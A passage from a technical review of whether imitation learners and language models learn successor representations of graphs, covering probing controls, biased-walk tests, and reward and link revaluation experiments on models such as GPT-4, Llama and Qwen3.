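The experiments used more than 50,000 recordings for training and tested tasks that combined familiar steps in new ways. With written instructions, TRA completed 88.9% of trials that repeated similar steps, while the best other method completed 30%. The corresponding figures were 83.3% and 43.3% for trials with several food items, and 60% and 33.3% for trials where one step depended on another. On single-step tasks, TRA's advantage was not statistically significant. If TRA improved training in general, it should have helped there too, although with so few trials per task the tests could have missed a moderate improvement.

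The closest comparison is with GRIF, the same method without the loss on future states. GRIF failed every trial with written instructions in the last two groups. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the added loss, because ordinary imitation did better than GRIF on some of the same tasks, such as putting sushi and a mushroom in a bowl, where it succeeded in 60% of attempts.

In simulation the gains were less consistent. TRA raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 45.5% to 60.7% on a maze dataset designed to test stitching, but lowered success from 24.5% to 17.0% on a football task also designed to test it. TRA also raised success from 24.0% to 35.4% on a maze dataset that wasn't designed to require stitching, which suggests that part of its benefit isn't specific to stitching.

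### Testing whether the horizon matters

An extra loss might help by giving the encoder more to learn from, whatever the loss predicts. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* tests this by varying how far ahead the prediction is. Its method, BYOL-γ, predicts the network's own vector for a later state, again choosing the distance ahead according to γ. Setting γ to 0 turns it into next-state prediction. The method doesn't push away unrelated states or use a TD update. The researchers prove that under certain conditions, including equally likely movement in both directions, it approximates a decomposition of M into its eigenvectors.

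The table shows average success rates on eight simulated tasks. In the mazes designed to test stitching, each training recording covered at most four cells, and the test routes were longer.

| Loss added to imitation | Five tasks with direct state readings | Three tasks with images | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 34% | 26% |
| Next state only | 23% | 32% | 26% |
| TRA | 26% | 28% | 27% |
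| TD version of M | 32% | 31% | 32% |
| BYOL-γ | 33% | 37% | 35% |

Next-state prediction gave no overall gain. The version in the table also lacks some other parts of BYOL-γ, but when the researchers changed only γ in the full method, average success on seven tasks fell from 33% to 24%. They chose the best of four weights for each added loss in each environment. Plain imitation didn't have this advantage, but next-state prediction did, so tuning can't explain the difference between next-state prediction and BYOL-γ.

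This is good evidence that the horizon matters, at least when the agent receives direct state readings. It doesn't completely rule out easier optimisation as an explanation. Consecutive states of a walking robot are nearly identical, so predicting the next one may be too easy to teach the encoder much. With images, the gains were small, and TRA and the TD version did worse than plain imitation. In the largest mazes, every method failed to reach the furthest goals, which required joining about eight recordings.

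Only the TD version directly trains the link from A to C. BYOL-γ and TRA take their future states from a single recording, so neither ever uses C as a future state for A. TRA may even push A's and C's vectors apart, because it treats states from different recordings as unrelated. BYOL-γ can still bring them together indirectly, by making A's vector similar to B's and B's similar to C's. It did slightly better than the TD version, which suggests that a network can learn useful long-range structure from overlapping shorter relationships.

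### Global structure from single links

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a model can learn global structure from single links alone. The researchers trained sequence models to memorise a graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. In some training examples, the model had to name a neighbour of a given node. In others, it had to produce the whole path from the centre to a given endpoint. The test used paths that the model had never had to produce, although it had learned every link in them.

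The first node is the hard part because the model must choose the right branch before writing anything else. A model that stored only a table of links would have to trace the path back from its end, through six to ten links in some of the graphs. When the path-finding examples trained only this first choice, a transformer and Mamba, another kind of sequence model, could still make it for unseen paths. Accuracy reached 100% in some cases, and the graphs had up to 50,000 nodes.

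The models had given similar vectors to nodes on the same path, so a model could find the right branch just by comparing the vector for the path's end with those of the centre's neighbours. When the researchers froze the vectors at their random starting values, the models failed.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained the models only on single links, without any path-finding examples. The first and last nodes of a long path never occur together in such data, so the structure extends beyond observed pairs. But the models needed further training to use it for path-finding. Once trained to choose the first node on some of the paths, they did well on the others.

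This undermines the inference that a model won't learn long-range structure if the loss doesn't require it. In tests on small graphs, the networks had enough capacity to store a plain table of links and could do so after two training steps, whereas the geometry took about 100. For sparse graphs, the table is also about as compact as the geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore reject the usual explanations based on limited capacity or ease of learning, but leave open why deeper models go on to form the geometry.

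In a simpler two-layer model, they found that training favours the smooth eigenvectors of the graph, which M also weights most heavily. But for a ring or a grid, that model kept only two eigenvectors, while M keeps them all. Some of the deeper models put neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. On a ring with an even number of nodes, M gives this zigzag pattern the least weight. These models learn global structure, but it isn't reliably a successor representation.

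It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond these graphs. The researchers tested mostly path-like and tree-like graphs with small and medium-sized models, and they caution that relationships in language are presented much less neatly. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studies random facts instead. It proves that when a transformer answers questions that chain several facts without writing out the intermediate steps, there is a trade-off between how much it can store and how many layers it needs.

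Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the ALPINE models failed because they trained on whole paths rather than separate links. But Zhong and colleagues included every link as a separate example, and next-token training still did poorly on the harder routes. More likely, the problem was that their links ran in only one direction. On the large path graphs, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that models needed each link in both directions to solve unseen paths. That would make sense if the geometry depends on smooth eigenvectors, which a one-way chain doesn't have. Adding reversed links to the ALPINE training data would test this directly.

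## How to tell a successor representation from structures that resemble it

Two-way links help a model learn the shape of a graph, but they make it harder to tell which structure the model has learned. When a walker crosses each link equally often in both directions, a successor representation (a table of expected future visits) looks much like a table of past visits, a table of distances or the result of one round of neighbour averaging. Nearly all the published evidence on language models comes from walks of this kind.

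### Four states in a ring

The following example is an invented illustration, small enough to check by hand. Four states form a ring, and a walker moves one step clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability. Let γ = 0.5, and call the discounted visits to the starting state a, to each of its neighbours b, and to the opposite state c. The equation M = I + γPM then gives

a = 1 + b/2, b = (a + c)/4, c = b/2

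Adding the first and last equations gives a + c = 1 + b, so b = (1 + b)/4 and b = 1/3. The row of M, going clockwise from the start, is (1.167, 0.333, 0.167, 0.333). The table gives this row's correlations with four simpler patterns.

| Pattern | Row for the starting state | Correlation with M |
|---|---|---|
| One round of neighbour averaging, I + γP | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 | 0.995 |
| A marker for the current state, I | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.98 |
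| Distance kernel, γᵈ | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Transition matrix, P | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | −0.43 |

Three of the four patterns are nearly indistinguishable from M, including one with no information about the graph. P correlates poorly with M because of a single entry. M counts the walker's current visit, so its largest entry is for the starting state, where P has a zero. Some papers start counting from the next step instead. The row of M then becomes (0.333, 0.667, 0.333, 0.667), and its correlation with P is exactly 1.

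A network's activations may match the successor matrix M better than the one-step transition matrix P just because they contain a strong signal of the current state, so a better match with M is weak evidence for a successor representation.

### The same comparison on a larger graph

The best-known comparison of M with P in a language model effectively used columns rather than rows. For each node, Demircan and colleagues tracked its entry in the learner's current row through the walk and searched the autoencoder's latents for the best match. Once the learner has settled on M, these entries all come from the node's column of M. As on the ring, their walker visits all 15 nodes equally often in the long run, so the ring calculation carries over to their graph, with columns in place of rows.

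The next table does this for a node that isn't a bottleneck, using their discount factor of 0.99 and a fully learned M. Each row covers the case where a latent holds one particular pattern.

| Pattern held by the latent | Correlation with M | Correlation with P |
|---|---|---|
| One round of neighbour averaging | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Distance kernel | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Marker for the current node | 0.59 | −0.16 |
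| P | 0.69 | 1 |

The patterns are easier to tell apart here than on the small ring, and P no longer correlates negatively with M. But a latent holding any of the first three patterns would still match M better than it matches P. The published result, 0.62 for M and 0.49 for P, is consistent with all three patterns.

The calculation is only a guide to the experiment, because M was far from fully learned there. Demircan and colleagues also scored M and P separately, each on the latent that matched it best, so a network with a separate latent for P would have scored well on both. The lower score for P is some evidence that no single latent tracked P closely, but that score doesn't favour M over neighbour averaging or a map of distances.

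No comparison of activations can separate M from personalized PageRank, a measure from web search that ranks pages by how often a random surfer visits them while repeatedly returning to one chosen page. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) equates the two. Suppose the surfer returns to page s with probability 1 − γ at each step. The share of time spent on each page, π, then satisfies π = (1 − γ)1ₛ + γπP, so π is (1 − γ) times row s of M. A perfect match with M would show that a network spreads activity over the graph in this way, but not that it does so to predict.

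### A walk that prefers one direction

If the walker on the four-state ring instead goes clockwise 90% of the time, the distance between two states stays the same, but the expected visits change.

| Pattern | Start | Clockwise neighbour | Opposite | Anticlockwise neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Averaging over next states | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Averaging over previous states | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |
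| Distance kernel | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| M of the unbiased walk | 1.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

When the walker on a ring usually steps clockwise, the successor representation M gives the clockwise neighbour about three times as much weight as the anticlockwise one, while the distance kernel gives them equal weight. An attention head that copies the previous word produces the opposite imbalance, because the walker usually arrives from the anticlockwise side. The direction of the imbalance therefore distinguishes prediction from copying, which has been proposed as an explanation of Llama's grids. Differences in word frequency can't explain the result, because the biased walker still visits every state on the ring equally often.

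A symmetric result would be harder to interpret. Keck and colleagues show that their family of learning rules produces the successor representation of a mixture of two transition matrices:

α/(α + β) · P(forward) + β/(α + β) · P(backward)

Here α and β set how strongly the rule responds to each order of events, and P(backward) gives the probabilities of where the walker has just come from. The rule gives M when β = 0, and when α = 0 it gives the predecessor representation, which sums over past states instead of future ones. When α and β are equal, it gives the last row of the table, whichever way the walker prefers to go. A network with symmetric entries might therefore hold either distances or a discounted sum that ignores the order of events. Keck and colleagues suggest that such a sum encodes more of the shape of the space and less of how the agent moves through it.

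The usual Dirichlet energy and principal component plots can't show this asymmetry, because the distance between two vectors is the same in both directions. Even the rows of M for the biased walk form an ordinary ring when plotted. Researchers have to examine individual entries, which usually means training a probe.

For any one walk, a probe might produce the rows of M from vectors that only identify the words. Researchers can test for this by training the probe on several policies over the same graph and testing it on a policy left out of training. The probe's output should change with the policy if the activations contain M, but will stay much the same if they only identify the current word. The policies can differ in more than direction. For example, a walker could avoid one link or linger in one region, which would change M without changing any distances.

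### More than one step ahead

A clockwise bias alone doesn't distinguish M from averaging over next states, because both favour the clockwise neighbour. They differ at the opposite state, where the entry is 0.24 in M and 0 after one round of averaging. Comparing only states two or more steps apart focuses on this difference and also removes the entry for the current state, which dominated the first comparison.

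On a long line with an unbiased walk, the successor representation M has the same shape as a distance kernel. M falls by the same factor r at each step away from the start, and the equation for M requires r = γ(1 + r²)/2, so r is about 0.63 when γ = 0.9. Apart from its overall size, M is then identical to a distance kernel with a discount of 0.63. A researcher who adjusts the kernel's discount to get the best fit, as Fang and Rajan did, would find no difference between them.

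Graphs with narrow passages work better, even when the walk is unbiased. In Demircan and colleagues' graph, a bottleneck node has three neighbours in its own community and one in the next. With γ = 0.9, a walker starting at the bottleneck can expect 1.14 discounted visits to each neighbour in its own community and 0.74 to the one across the bridge. P, one round of averaging and the distance kernel each give all four neighbours the same value. The existing recordings from Llama could be enough to test for this difference. A clear difference would rule out those three simpler patterns, though several rounds of averaging would also give higher values to neighbours in the walker's own community.

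The graph experiments include another useful case that no one seems to have used. For their ring, Park and colleagues gave Llama random pairs of neighbouring words instead of a walk, and Lepori and colleagues did the same for words arranged on a line. If the pairs are independent, the word after a pair can come from anywhere on the ring, so the graph affects the true future only one step ahead, and only from the first word of a pair. The ring still appeared in Llama's activations, so it can appear without a long walk. Any two-step structure in those activations would have to come from the model joining separate pairs, because the prompt contains no two-step walks.

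### Whether one discount factor fits

To distinguish M from repeated averaging, researchers need to check whether each further step has γ times the weight of the one before. The eigenvectors of P make this easier. M multiplies an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1/(1 − γλ), so the reciprocal of this multiplier is a straight line when plotted against λ. With γ = 0.9, the reciprocals for λ = 1, 0 and −1 are 0.1, 1 and 1.9, which are evenly spaced. One round of averaging gives unevenly spaced reciprocals of 0.53, 1 and 10.

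In a language model, the measurement would need many random assignments of words to positions, so that the words' meanings average out. It would also be approximate, because attention heads transform the vectors they copy.

If the points fall on a line, the slope gives an estimate of γ. The estimate should be consistent across parts of a graph and across graphs of different shapes. Early layers might give a shorter horizon if the network is still building up the sum, but the estimates should stop changing once the sum is complete. A network could adapt its horizon to each task, so different values wouldn't disprove M, but they would make the claim harder to test, because fitting a new γ for every layer and task can make many smooth patterns look like M. A stricter procedure would estimate γ on one graph and keep it fixed for the others.

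### How well an untrained network can score

Even a well-chosen target can produce misleading results if the probe can predict it in an easier way. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) give an unusually thorough example from a different problem. They studied Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as it handled simulated customer-service requests by calling software tools. One call often needs information that an earlier call returned, which creates a one-way link from the earlier call to the later one. For example, a lookup might return a customer's ID that a later call uses.

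They trained a linear probe on the residual stream to predict whether two calls had such a link. They used 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 conversations and tested the probe on conversations left out of its training data. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen linked pair above a randomly chosen unlinked pair, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| What the probe received | AUROC |
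|---|---|
| Activations of the trained model | 0.869 |
| Overlapping text, tool names and positions, without the model | 0.830 |
| Positions of the two calls only | 0.792 |
| Activations of the same network with random weights | 0.755 |
| Activations of the trained model, with shuffled labels (best of 500 runs) | 0.565 |

The untrained network achieved about 69% of the trained model's margin over guessing. Its activations still reflected where each call came in the conversation, and early calls tend to supply inputs to later ones. Positions alone scored 0.792. Adding the untrained network's activations lowered the score to 0.738, while adding the trained model's activations raised it to 0.869. The best estimate of what training contributes is therefore much smaller than the gap between 0.869 and the 0.5 expected from guessing.

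The shuffled-label control did not reveal this. It tests whether a probe is powerful enough to fit arbitrary labels, and this probe wasn't. It can't detect a real regularity that is unrelated to what the model has learned. The recent words in a random walk have such a regularity, so a study of M needs to run its probe on an untrained copy of the model and on simple records of recent words, as well as on shuffled labels.

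Sun and Kazakov also tested direction and distance. When they swapped the two calls' activations without retraining the probe, the score fell from 0.869 to 0.724. They conclude that the model encodes the link's direction. However, the activations also encode each call's position, so the swap would also lower the score of a probe that relied on order alone.

The score was 0.869 for direct links, 0.974 for links through one intermediate call and 0.995 for longer chains. This rise with distance looks even more like long-range structure, but the unlinked pairs in the longer-range test were easier to rule out, as Sun and Kazakov acknowledge. Positions alone scored 0.823 for indirect links, and the trained model scored 0.163 higher. That advantage varied between datasets, and disappeared in one where the model wrote out its whole plan at once and the order of the calls already revealed most of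 the links. None of these tests involves discounted visits, so they don't directly show whether the model has a successor representation.

### Searching many features, and changing them

Searching through many latents also requires a correction, because the best match can score well by chance. Suppose an autoencoder has 30 active latents, and each takes an unrelated random value at each of 15 nodes. The best of the 30 will typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with any given column of M. This figure is only a rough guide to Demircan and colleagues' experiment, where the latents had to follow a series that changed over 400 steps, but chance may still account for a good part of each score. Researchers can estimate how much by repeatedly shuffling which node each column belongs to, rerunning the entire search and recording the best correlation each time.

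Demircan and colleagues tested their bottleneck classifier on new word positions, but every run used the same graph, so the classifier could still have learned something specific to that graph. Training a probe on some graphs and testing it on others would be stricter. The linear map that turns rows of P into rows of M is different for each graph, so if a network stored only P, the probe would predict M less well on a new graph.

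Interventions can then show whether information a probe can read has any effect. Sun and Kazakov replaced activations at one tool call with those from another conversation. In one of the later layers, this slightly shifted the probe's reading at a later, unaltered call. The agent's actual next tool call never changed. For M, the most useful intervention would be to alter the entries for distant states without changing the next-step probabilities, and then measure a prediction about the more distant future.

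### Which tests researchers have run

The table lists the main tests in the studies closest to the question. "Distant states" means states or tool calls that are two or more steps apart.

| Study | Pattern compared with activations | Distant states | Direction or policy | Controls and interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demircan and colleagues | M and P | Only within M as a whole | Not tested | New word positions; one latent switched off |
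| Park and colleagues | Graph links and smooth eigenvectors | Only through the eigenvectors | Not tested | Standardised vectors; vectors moved within the plot |
| Arditi | Grid shape in a plot | Not scored | Not tested | Heads switched off, compared with random heads |
| Ransome | Shapes of several graphs in plots | Not scored | Not tested | Directions erased, compared with random directions |
| Kowalyshyn and colleagues | Links of two competing graphs | Not scored | Not tested | Patching; steering compared with random and shuffled-label vectors |
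| Lepori and colleagues | Graph links and grid distances | Scored as distances | Not tested | Representations reused in new tasks |
| Fang and Rajan | Distance kernel | Scored as distances | Not tested | Uncorrelated inputs; masked attention |
| Sun and Kazakov | Links between tool calls | Scored as indirect links | Direction only | Untrained network; positions alone; shuffled labels; held-out conversations; patching |

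No published experiment appears to have compared a next-token predictor's activations with the matching M after varying the policy on a fixed graph or using one-way links. The grid-walker study and the maze study by Shilova and colleagues came closest to varying the policy, but neither compared its networks' maps with M.

In language models, the closest attempt to draw this distinction is *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026), which examined a model solving a labyrinth described in its prompt. Positions with the same best move had similar activations in every prompt format. When the prompt included a text drawing of the labyrinth, positions with equivalent roles in it had more similar activations than positions that only shared the same depth. This was not the case when the prompt gave a list of links. The policy stayed the same throughout,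 so the study did not test whether the activations change with the policy. Two positions can also share a best move but lead to quite different places, so the similarity between such positions does not show that the activations encode where the model will go.

Suitable data would be easy to generate. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) already uses walks that follow some links more often than others, on random graphs with 8,000 nodes, though its purpose is to measure how prediction improves with scale. Running the original ring experiment with a biased walk would require changing only the prompts. Yang and colleagues' theory for Llama's grids assumes that links have equal weights in both directions, so it doesn't predict what a clockwise walk should produce.

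## Whether models use the structure when the goal or the question changes

An agent that stores the successor matrix M can calculate the value of each state under a new reward without taking another step, which is the main reason engineers build such agents. A network whose activations contain a decodable map gets this benefit only if it can apply the map to a goal or question that its experience didn't prepare it for. The interventions on Llama that switched off a latent or patched in a vector from another prompt don't test this, because the researchers measured next-word predictions in the same kind of walk.

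Psychologists call the ability latent learning, a term from experiments in which rats explored a maze without reward and later went straight to the food. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability when the experience is stored in their weights. A language model trained on a fact stated in one direction often can't answer the reverse question, but it can when the original sentence is in its prompt. Models performed better when the researchers gave them a retrieval system that put the right past experience into the context. The prompt is therefore the most promising place to look for models applying a learned structure to new goals, if they can do so at all.

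### Grids that models encode and rarely apply

Lepori and colleagues tested four open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. They arranged 16 or 25 common words in a grid or a line. They presented the grids as random walks and the lines as random pairs of neighbours. As the context grew, the words' vectors generally came to match the layout, though the match sometimes worsened later. For each model and layout, they used the context length at which the distances between vectors best matched the distances between words in the layout.

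Their first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In the Prefilled condition, the walk began the model's own reply, so the model could just continue it. In the Instruction condition, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to name a valid next word a few formatting tokens later. With 1,000 arrangements of words per layout, the models reliably gave a valid word in the Prefilled condition but often failed to in the Instruction condition. Yet the layout was about as clear in their activations in the Instruction condition, if anything slightly clearer. Extending the context to 1,500 didn't help.

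Copying is one possible, simple explanation for the gap between the Prefilled and Instruction conditions. An induction head starts its search from the current token. In the Prefilled condition, that token is the last word of the walk, but in the Instruction condition it is a formatting token, so the model must first retrieve the last word. A model that relied on a map would also need to find its place first, so we can't tell from the gap which mechanism makes the predictions. The gap does show that a clear layout isn't enough for good predictions.

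The second experiment tested the models on a new question about the same layout. After the walk, the models saw examples, usually ten, of a rule that paired each word with the one a fixed number of steps down the grid or along the line. They then had to apply the rule to a new word. A model can get some one-step answers right without using the rule, because guessing any neighbour seen in the walk scores about 53% on the lines and 31% to 33% on the grids. The models did poorly throughout, and their best results on grids were about 40%, for one-step and two-step rules on the smaller grid.

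Even that 40% may depend little on the map. On the 16-word grid, the two-step rule has only eight valid pairs, and every word belongs to exactly one of them. The prompt gave six pairs as examples, so the examples and the query used 13 words and left three. A model that guessed at random among those three would be right a third of the time.

When Lepori and colleagues listed the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75% on the smaller grid, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. They also found that the words' vectors matched the layout less well in the rule examples than in the walk, as if the models had failed to carry the map over to the new task.

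A successor representation alone wouldn't solve this task. An unbiased walker starting at the centre of a 5 by 5 grid visits the cells two steps up, down, left and right equally often on average, so the centre's row of M has the same value for all four. A model using M would have to reconstruct the layout from many rows and work out the direction from the examples. Neither passing nor failing the task would therefore show whether a model has learned M.

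### Demonstrations from other worlds

Matsutani and colleagues replied in September 2026 that models can use such maps if the prompt includes worked examples. They gave each model up to 32 complete demonstrations before the final problem. Each demonstration had its own walk, rule examples and correct answer, and put the fruit names in new positions. The rule was always to move two steps to the right. The five layouts were 4 by 4, 5 by 5 and 3 by 5 grids with square cells, a 4 by 4 triangular grid, and a 4 by 4 torus, in which each edge joins the opposite edge. The walks were short, at 48 to 80 words. The researchers excluded problems where the answer appeared exactly two places from the query word in the walk, so that a model couldn't find it by counting along the text.

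Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations in all three main models, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, even when the demonstrations used different layouts from the final problem. Lepori and colleagues had found little improvement in a similar test with three solved problems before the query. But their test kept the same words in the same places, and Matsutani and colleagues scored answers more leniently, by taking the word on the graph that the model gave the highest probability.

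To measure the map, the researchers trained a probe to project each word's vector into two dimensions (four for the torus) so that neighbours on the graph lay close together. The probe identified neighbours about equally well with any number of demonstrations, and much better than with random vectors. But the map's location within the activations changed. A probe trained on prompts with demonstrations often failed on prompts without them, so the model had encoded the same layout in different directions.

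Part of the improvement comes from elimination rather than from learning the map. On the 4 by 4 grid, the examples again left only three unused words, and the models learned to choose among them. When the researchers shuffled the order of the final walk, which destroys most of the evidence about the layout, the Qwen3 models did nearly as well as before. Larger commercial models did lose accuracy, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra, which scored above 80% with 32 demonstrations and an intact walk, without writing out any reasoning. When they chose among the unused words, several models also did better than the one in three expected by chance, so elimination can't explain all of the gain.

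### Erasing the map with and without demonstrations

To test whether the models used the map, the researchers then removed the probe's directions from the vectors of the words in the final walk. They did this at every layer, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this up to 20 times. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, scaled so that each vector changed by the same amount. This control is much stricter than the random directions in Ransome's experiment.

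The table shows the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer, averaged over the five layouts. A fall of 0.1 means the model gave that answer about 10% less probability than before.

| Model | Map erased, no demonstrations | Random directions, no demonstrations | Map erased, 16 demonstrations | Random directions, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.134 | 0.269 | 0.125 | 0.092 |
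| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.143 | 0.061 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.012 | 0.116 | 0.062 | 0.050 |

Erasing the map did less harm than the random change when there were no demonstrations, but slightly more when there were 16. The shift was in the same direction for all 15 combinations of model and layout, and was statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations make models use the map more, though still only partly.

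Most of the shift, however, comes from the control. Averaged over the three models, the harm from random changes fell from 0.176 without demonstrations to 0.062 with them, while the harm from erasing the map barely changed, from 0.085 to 0.083. If demonstrations make a model more robust to any disturbance, comparing each result with its control is reasonable, and the map did become more important relative to other directions. But only the largest model clearly depended more on the map in absolute terms, and erasing it from that model removed only about 6% of the correct answer's probability. The erasure may also have been incomplete, since the probes' accuracy fell gradually over the rounds.

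A model that fails a new question may still have learned the layout, and the right prompt can get the model to make some use of it. Failure alone is therefore weaker evidence that the layout is missing. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* shows that the models didn't apply the layout under the prompts it tested, but not that they couldn't. But the probe that Matsutani and colleagues used detects neighbours, and a representation made by one round of neighbour averaging would pass it. Better prompting can't show that the representation is a table of expected visits.

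### Changing rewards and links in a text prompt

None of these tasks includes a reward, so none can serve as a revaluation test. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) ran revaluation tests on language models including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude. The tests were text versions of tasks from experiments in which people had seen pictures or videos.

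In a typical prompt, the lobby has doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which has 10 dollars, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which has 50. The model should choose room 2. In the reward condition, the prompt then changes the amount in room 5 to 100 dollars. In the transition condition, it instead changes the routes so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. Either change makes room 1 the right choice.

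As in the human version of the test, a learner with a stored M would switch to room 1 after the reward change. After the link change, it would stay with room 2, because M's row for room 1 still predicts room 5.

A transformer could make the same mistake. It computes each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it, so anything it computed about room 1 early in the prompt does not change when the new links appear. To answer the question, the model can use that earlier result or go back to the separate links and join them again.

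The full study used 15 kinds of task, three settings for the randomness of the output, and six graphs: a short line of rooms like the one above, a seven-node tree, a longer version of the line with random transitions, and three larger graphs made up of clusters. The states were rooms numbered in order, rooms in no order, or people linked by social ties. The table shows the average share of correct answers for five of the models in the conditions closest to the test for M. In policy revaluation, new rewards also change the best action at an intermediate state. A learner with the M of its old policy should tend to fail that condition, for the same reason as the agent at the fork that had never chosen D.

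| Model | Rewards changed | Links changed | Links changed, random transitions | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Claude 1 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Pythia 20B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

No model clearly shows the pattern expected from a stored M, a high score in the first column and low scores in the other three. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1 did about as well after link changes as after reward changes. Every model did badly in policy revaluation, but a harder graph or more options could explain that. Among the language models in the table, Pythia comes closest to the pattern, scoring highest after reward changes. But its score was only 0.13 lower after the simple link changes, and the averages mix different graphs. People show a partial version of the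 pattern, adjusting better to new rewards than to new links, and *Children leverage predictive representations for flexible, value-guided choice* (2026) reports early use of the successor representation in children.

The difference between reward changes and link changes depends on the graph, whereas a stored M should make link changes harder on every graph. In a supplement, Momennejad and colleagues fitted a regression to the scores of all the models, with separate terms for graphs, subjects and conditions. Adding up the published coefficients gives odds of success on the 16-node clustered graph that are three to seven times higher after reward changes than after link changes, depending on the subject. On the seven-node tree, the odds are higher after link changes for all three subjects.

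The prompts also allow shortcuts. In the six-room example, guessing is right half the time, and a model that switched its choice after any reported change would pass both conditions. A control in which the best choice stays the same after a change would detect such a model.

On a densely clustered graph, GPT-4 could correctly list which states were connected. But when Momennejad and colleagues asked for the shortest path to a state one cluster away, it failed all 30 attempts at the lowest randomness setting and succeeded at most 10% of the time at higher settings. It invented links, took needlessly long routes and went round in loops. One would expect nearly the opposite from a learner with M, which may have no list of separate links but can compare neighbours by how strongly each leads to the goal.

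These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. No one appears to have published a rerun of the matched reward and link changes on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work is *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), in which models choose repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward change without warning. Any kind of learner could adjust slowly in this task, because the task has no intermediate states whose links could change separately from the rewards.

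### Links joined only when the question comes

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) looks inside models for the difference that revaluation tests try to detect from behavior. The study covered 11 open-weight models with about 600 million to 70 billion weights. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about a relationship that followed from them. Models with more than about ten billion weights could usually answer correctly, even when the names were random strings of letters.

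To find out when the models combined the two statements, the researchers built a mixture of activations from two prompts:

1. They recorded the vectors for the prompt above, in which Carol is Alice's granddaughter.
2. They recorded the vectors for a second prompt, in which Beth is Alice's mother and Carol is still Beth's daughter. Carol is then Alice's sister.
3. They replaced the vectors for the last part of the first prompt, including Carol's name, with those from the second, and asked how Carol and Alice were related.

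If Carol's vector already contained her relationship to Alice, the model should answer that they are sisters. If it contained only her link to Beth, the model should combine that link with the first statement and answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The models mostly combined the links when answering. Some answers, especially about family trees, shifted towards what a stored relationship would predict, so the models may sometimes combine links in advance.

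A model that stores separate links and joins them on demand should adapt to changed links as well as changed rewards, like a model-based learner, so the failure typical of a stored M would be unlikely in these tasks. However, Qin and colleagues gave the links in plain words and never changed them within a prompt. Their test could also detect only a record of how the text had led to Carol. On a walk along these links, Carol would come after Alice, but Alice's name came first in the text, so its vector couldn't contain anything about Carol. A long random walk returns to the same words many times, which gives a model far more opportunity to build up expected visits.

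Despite the failures on grids, the experiments also show models using a structure. After Qin and colleagues edited a few of the stored entries that attention heads retrieve, the model named Daisy, from another prompt, as Beth's mother, but still named Beth as Alice's daughter. Lepori and colleagues got better scores by listing coordinates. Together, these results suggest that models apply relationships stated in the prompt more readily than a layout they have to infer from a walk.

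### When a model can write before it answers

Written reasoning makes revaluation tests much harder to interpret. A model that writes "room 3 now leads to room 6, so room 1 leads to 50 dollars" has recomputed the route from single links, regardless of what its activations contained beforehand. The written steps serve the same function as replay, which lets even an agent with a stored M pass the tests. Qin and colleagues similarly argue that once a model can reason in text, building the map and drawing conclusions from it are no longer separate stages.

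Such reasoning doesn't always help. Momennejad and colleagues added instructions for systematic search to GPT-4's prompts, which helped it count clusters and find paths within a cluster but barely helped it find paths to the next cluster. Lepori and colleagues gave their rule task to four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller Gemini model. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy was far lower on grids. Both Gemini models answered almost perfectly, however, when the prompt listed the coordinates. Turning off the smaller Gemini model's reasoning sometimes raised its accuracy sharply, especially for the next word on a line. Limiting the larger one to 128 reasoning tokens usually lowered its accuracy.

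Reasoning can also change what a probe finds. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded maps of a grid from an agent's activations before and after it reasoned about its next move. The probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the goal's position was among the details that became harder to decode. A researcher who probed only after the reasoning might conclude that the model had a poor map, when it may have already used the map to choose a move.

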